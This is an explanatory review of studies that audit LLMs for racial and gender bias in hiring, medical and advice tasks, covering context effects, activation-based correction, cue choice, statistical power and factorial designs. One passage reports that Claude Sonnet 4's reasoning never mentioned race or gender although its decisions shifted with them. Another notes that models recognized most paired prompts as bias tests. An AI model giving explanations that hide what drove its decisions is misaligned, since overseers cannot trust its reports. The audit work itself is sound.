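*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) provides the best evidence that context matters. Karvonen and Marks took 111 real résumés from information technology workers and changed the names and pronouns to suggest a Black or White man or woman. They tested commercial models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and four open models with 12 to 27 billion parameters. Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions, ranging from a short reminder that discrimination is illegal to several paragraphs on equal treatment.

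With a simple prompt, the average racial gap was 2 points or less in every model. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as a description of company culture from Meta's careers page. In some tests, they also asked the model to reason briefly before answering, or told it to accept only about the top 10% of candidates. The table gives the gap in favor of Black applicants in percentage points, averaged over the four instructions, with the share of all applicants accepted in brackets.

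| Prompt | Claude | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, direct answer | 1.1 (84%) | 0.5 (80%) | 1.1 (75%) |
| Meta description, direct answer | 8.9 (68%) | 8.4 (49%) | 6.6 (59%) |
| Meta description, reasoning first | 2.4 (84%) | 0.1 (87%) | 3.8 (80%) |
| Meta description, reasoning first, top 10% only | 7.8 (62%) | 7.3 (47%) | 4.6 (20%) |

The largest average gap was almost 12 points, for the open model Mistral Small 24B with Meta's description, and it reached 15 points with one of the four instructions. Every clear gap favored Black applicants over White ones or women over men, though the gender gaps were usually smaller. Removing the phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

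Karvonen and Marks conclude that asking for reasoning removed the gap and that the hiring limit brought it back. This is clear for Gemini but less clear for the other models. GPT-4o's gap barely changed when they added the limit, and the Claude column switches from Claude Sonnet 4 in the first two rows to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the last two.

The acceptance rates may explain part of the pattern. A slight preference changes the decision only for applicants close to the threshold, and far fewer are that close when a model accepts 87% of applicants than when it accepts about half. This probably doesn't explain all of it, because Mistral's preference seems to have grown too. It gave Black-named applicants about 1.2 times the odds of an interview with the simple prompt and 1.6 times with Meta's description. An auditor should still report acceptance rates beside the gaps and test at the rate the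 employer will use.

Results from one realistic prompt did not predict those from another. When Karvonen and Marks used General Motors' description with the hiring limit, Mistral's gap was about 6 points, half its gap with Meta's description. Gemma 2 27B's gap was larger with General Motors' description, at 5 points compared with 2 for Meta's.

Mistral's 12-point gap, the largest of these, accounts for only about 1.4% of the variance in its decisions, by the formula for a group's first-order index. An audit of only the top-ranked inputs would therefore almost certainly leave out the name.

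Reading the models' reasoning would not have revealed the demographic bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision when the applicant's apparent race or gender changed, and none of the written reasoning mentioned race or gender. In one case, the model described the same military background as transferable experience when the résumé had a Black woman's name and as a reason for doubt when it had a White man's name.

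Context can also produce gaps in the opposite direction. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, varied the wording of job postings for six small open models and stated each candidate's gender or race outright. Words such as "competitive" and "decisive" lowered women's scores, while words such as "supportive" partly reversed the penalty. Phrases such as "seamless cultural fit" lowered the scores of non-White candidates, with effect sizes of 0.65 to 0.76 on a rank-based scale from 0 to 1. Job titles changed along with the wording in the main gender test, but not in the race test, so occupation may explain some of the gender effect.

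### Removing the signal inside the model

Since anti-bias instructions were unreliable, Karvonen and Marks tried changing the model's activations, the numbers it computes for each token at each layer. The method works as follows, separately for race and gender:

1. Run the model on artificial examples that differ in the attribute, and average the activations for each of the two groups.
2. Take the difference between the averages, rescale it and give it a length of 1. This is the direction u that best separates the group averages.
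3. Measure how far each group's average lies along u, and call the midpoint b.
4. While the model is reading a real résumé, move every activation v to that midpoint, using v′ = v − (v·u − b)u.

If text about one group averaged 3 along this direction and text about the other averaged 1, the edit would set every activation's value along this direction to 2. The rest of each activation stays the same, so the model keeps most of its other information.

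After the correction, average gaps were usually below 1 point and never above 2.4. The directions came from artificial examples, but the correction also worked on real résumés and with different company descriptions. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, scores fell by less than half a point for two of the four open models, by 1.1 points for a third and by 3.7 points for Gemma 3 12B.

The correction was less consistent than the averages suggest. Gemma 3 12B had an average gender gap of only 0.7 points afterwards, but the gap was 5.4 points in favor of women with one anti-bias instruction and 3.2 in favor of men with another. Some of this variation is probably noise, since there were only 111 résumés. The model's overall acceptance rate also rose from 53.5% to 67.0%. Closing the racial gap explains only part of that rise, because accepting everyone at the rate for Black applicants would have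 raised the overall rate only to 58.6%. An employer would therefore need to recheck who gets interviews, as well as whether the groups' acceptance rates match. The method also requires access to the model's activations, so someone who only rents a commercial model cannot use it.

### Which cue to vary

A name is only one way to signal a person's demographic group. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, compared names, explicit labels, earlier conversations with the model and, for race, dialect. They sent three models 14.8 million requests for medical, legal and salary advice and recorded how each cue changed the answers.

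Different types of cue for the same group had only partly overlapping effects, with an average correlation of about 0.66. When the cue type stayed the same and the group changed, the correlation was about 0.98. Adding a line about the user therefore changed the answers in much the same way whichever group it indicated. This does not rule out bias, because a constant penalty for one group would leave the correlation unchanged.

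The direction of the gap often depended on the cue. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least two cues gave clearly opposite results for race, and the same was true for gender. Tonneau and colleagues estimate that the direction found by an audit with a single cue would disagree with most of the other cues in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender, although the majority could also be wrong.

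One reason for the disagreement is that models recognize some cues far more readily than others. Llama 3.1 and GPT-5.2 identified a user as Black in about 99% of prompts that stated it, but in only 5% to 36% of those with a typically Black name. If swapping names produces no gap, the model may not have associated the name with a race. But a cue can have an effect even when the model doesn't recognize it. OLMo 2 never identified users as Black from African American dialect, yet dialect produced larger gaps in OLMo 2 than in the other two models.

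Names also signal more than race and gender, so an audit needs several for each group. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, used two White male names as the baseline for a set of medical cases. One small model, Gemma 3 12B, rated other patients' pain 0.13 points higher on average than Greg Baker's, but only 0.01 higher than Todd Walsh's. With Greg Baker alone, the researchers might have reported a bias against White men when the difference was specific to one name.

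*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) tested a common remedy, removing names, on 60 Japanese-format résumés. Across five models, résumés with women's names scored 0.16 points higher than those with men's names on a ten-point scale, although the gap for Llama 3.3 70B was not statistically clear. Telling the models to ignore gender made no clear difference. Removing the name eliminated 0.135 points of the 0.139-point effect of a female name.

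That reduction is almost inevitable, because the male and female versions differed only in the name, so removing it made the prompts identical. Real résumés contain other demographic clues. When Karvonen and Marks removed names and added membership in a college's alumni group, two open models favored applicants from historically Black colleges by almost 8 points. Redaction can also cause failures, as when GPT-4o refused 42% of the requests in which a placeholder replaced the Japanese applicant's name.

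### Which question to ask

The decision an auditor asks the model to make can affect the result as much as the demographic cue. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that, for the same résumé, a model was more likely to hire a woman and rated her as more qualified, but recommended lower pay. An auditor who asked only about hiring would have reported a bias toward women and missed the bias against them in pay.

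An earlier benchmark on charitable aid suggested that the response format could also reverse the result. Models favored minority applicants when they rated requests separately, but penalized some of these applicants when they ranked the requests. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested this for hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent five recent models 40,726 prompts and specified their main test in advance.

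The reversal did not appear. None of 36 planned comparisons, covering three domains, four groups and three response formats, was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. In hiring, Black names received ratings 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale, with a 95% interval of 0.002 to 0.092. With extra data, the difference in hiring rankings was 0.008 places, and the researchers could rule out a penalty as large as the biggest in the aid study. They could not rule out a penalty that large for rankings in lending or triage.

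Position in the list had a larger estimated effect than race or gender. Applicants listed first gained 0.11 places, or 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest demographic effect was 0.049 standard deviations. The data were too imprecise to show that position mattered more. Rotating the order keeps an auditor from mistaking the position effect for racial bias, which could easily happen if the White applicant were always listed first.

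Ranking otherwise identical applications side by side is uninformative for another reason. The models gave tied ranks in every such comparison, whether the applicants differed in race or only in a hobby. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked what these requests were for, the models described 89% as tests of fairness or bias. That figure fell to 2% when the applications also differed in quality, which is closer to what an employer would send.

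A prompt can also contain the answer, which leaves the model nothing to judge. In a pilot, Young and Matthews included each patient's own pain rating in the prompt, and the four models repeated that number in 61% to 100% of responses. Copied ratings could not have shown any bias, so the researchers removed the number before the main tests.

### How much a null result rules out

Young and Matthews' full audit covered 17 models in 24 configurations, which differed in settings such as whether the model reasoned before answering. The patients were White, Black, Hispanic or Asian men and women, and the prompt either stated their race and sex or implied them through a name. None of 1,386 comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons across the whole study. Six were significant under a weaker correction within individual models. In all six, the model favored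 Black patients, either rating their pain about 0.15 to 0.17 points higher on a ten-point scale or offering them an opioid about 10 percentage points more often.

The study provides good evidence of near-equal treatment in pain ratings when prompts are short and structured. On 50 cases written by a clinician, 237 of 238 differences were demonstrably smaller than a quarter of a point. The evidence on opioids is weaker. In the first part, which had only six cases, the researchers could not exclude differences of about 20 percentage points.

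A null result is therefore useful only with an estimate of what the test could have detected. Young and Matthews use the standard formula for an 80% chance of detection:

smallest detectable gap = 2.80·s/√n

Here, s is the standard deviation of the paired differences and n is the number of independent pairs. The auditor should also run each prompt more than once. In this study, changing the patient's identity changed an answer only slightly more often than asking the same question again.

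Vohra and Ravikiran checked their method by adding artificial disparities of known size to the rankings. They estimated 0.48 for an added disparity of 0.50, 0.19 for 0.25, and 0.08 for 0.10. The interval for the smallest included zero, so the check gave little assurance about effects as small as those in dispute.

### A small factorial design

An auditor can separate a cue's main effect from its interactions by testing every combination of cue, context and response format. This is a factorial design. Suppose the auditor chooses:

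- four names, two typical of Black applicants and two of White applicants
- three contexts: a plain job description, one with company details, and one with company details and a limit of the top 10%
- two formats: a direct yes or no, and brief reasoning followed by yes or no

That makes 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 prompts for each résumé, or 2,400 runs for 100 résumés. Running each prompt twice, to measure how much the model's answers vary when the prompt doesn't change, takes 4,800 runs. Changing one thing at a time from a starting prompt would need only seven prompts per résumé but could not measure interactions.

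The next table shows invented results, as the gap in favor of Black names in percentage points.

| | Plain | Company details | Company details, top 10% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 0 | 8 | 10 | 6 |
| Reasoning first | 0 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| Average | 0 | 4 | 8 | 4 |

The main effect of the name is the overall average gap, 4 points. The column averages show how the name interacts with context. The gap is 4 points below average with the plain description and 4 above with the hiring limit. The row averages show how the name interacts with format. The gap is 2 points above average for direct answers and 2 below when the model reasons first.

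For direct answers with company details, these pieces add up to 4 + 0 + 2 = 6 points, but the gap is 8. The other 2 points are a three-way interaction among name, context and format. Swapping names using only the plain description would have shown no gap in either format.

Interactions usually take more data to measure than main effects. Suppose the gap has a standard deviation of 0.25 across résumés within each combination of context and format, and varies independently between combinations. With 100 résumés, the auditor could detect an average gap of about 2.9 points across all six combinations, but a gap in any single combination would have to be at least 7 points to be detected. The smallest detectable difference between two contexts would also be 7 points. Detecting a 4-point difference between contexts would take about 306 résumés, or 7,344 runs.

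Every name must appear with every résumé, or at least with résumés of equal quality. Vohra and Ravikiran accidentally broke this rule in a side test of different wordings. The applications with Black names happened to be weaker, averaging 2.96 under the original wording, compared with 3.39 for those with White names. As a result, one new wording seemed to penalize Black names by 0.32 points, but the penalty shrank to 0.01 when the researchers compared the same applications.

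An auditor with plenty of résumés can assign each one to a single context and format and still test all four names on it. With 600 résumés, this also takes 2,400 runs and leaves 100 résumés for each combination of context and format. This design covers a wider range of applicants, but differences between the résumés make comparisons between contexts less precise.

An audit also needs to test each combination of race and gender. Kitahara and Yamaguchi cite an audit of more than 360,000 résumés in which leading models scored Black men lower but favored Black women. Averaging over all Black applicants would partly hide that difference. Two names for each combination would make eight names and 48 prompts per résumé.

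The auditor should run the whole design on the exact system the employer or hospital will use. Young and Matthews tested the same Gemma 3 model on their own computer and through a commercial service, with different numerical precision and software. The commercial version recommended the high opioid dose about 25 percentage points more often, although its pain ratings were almost the same.
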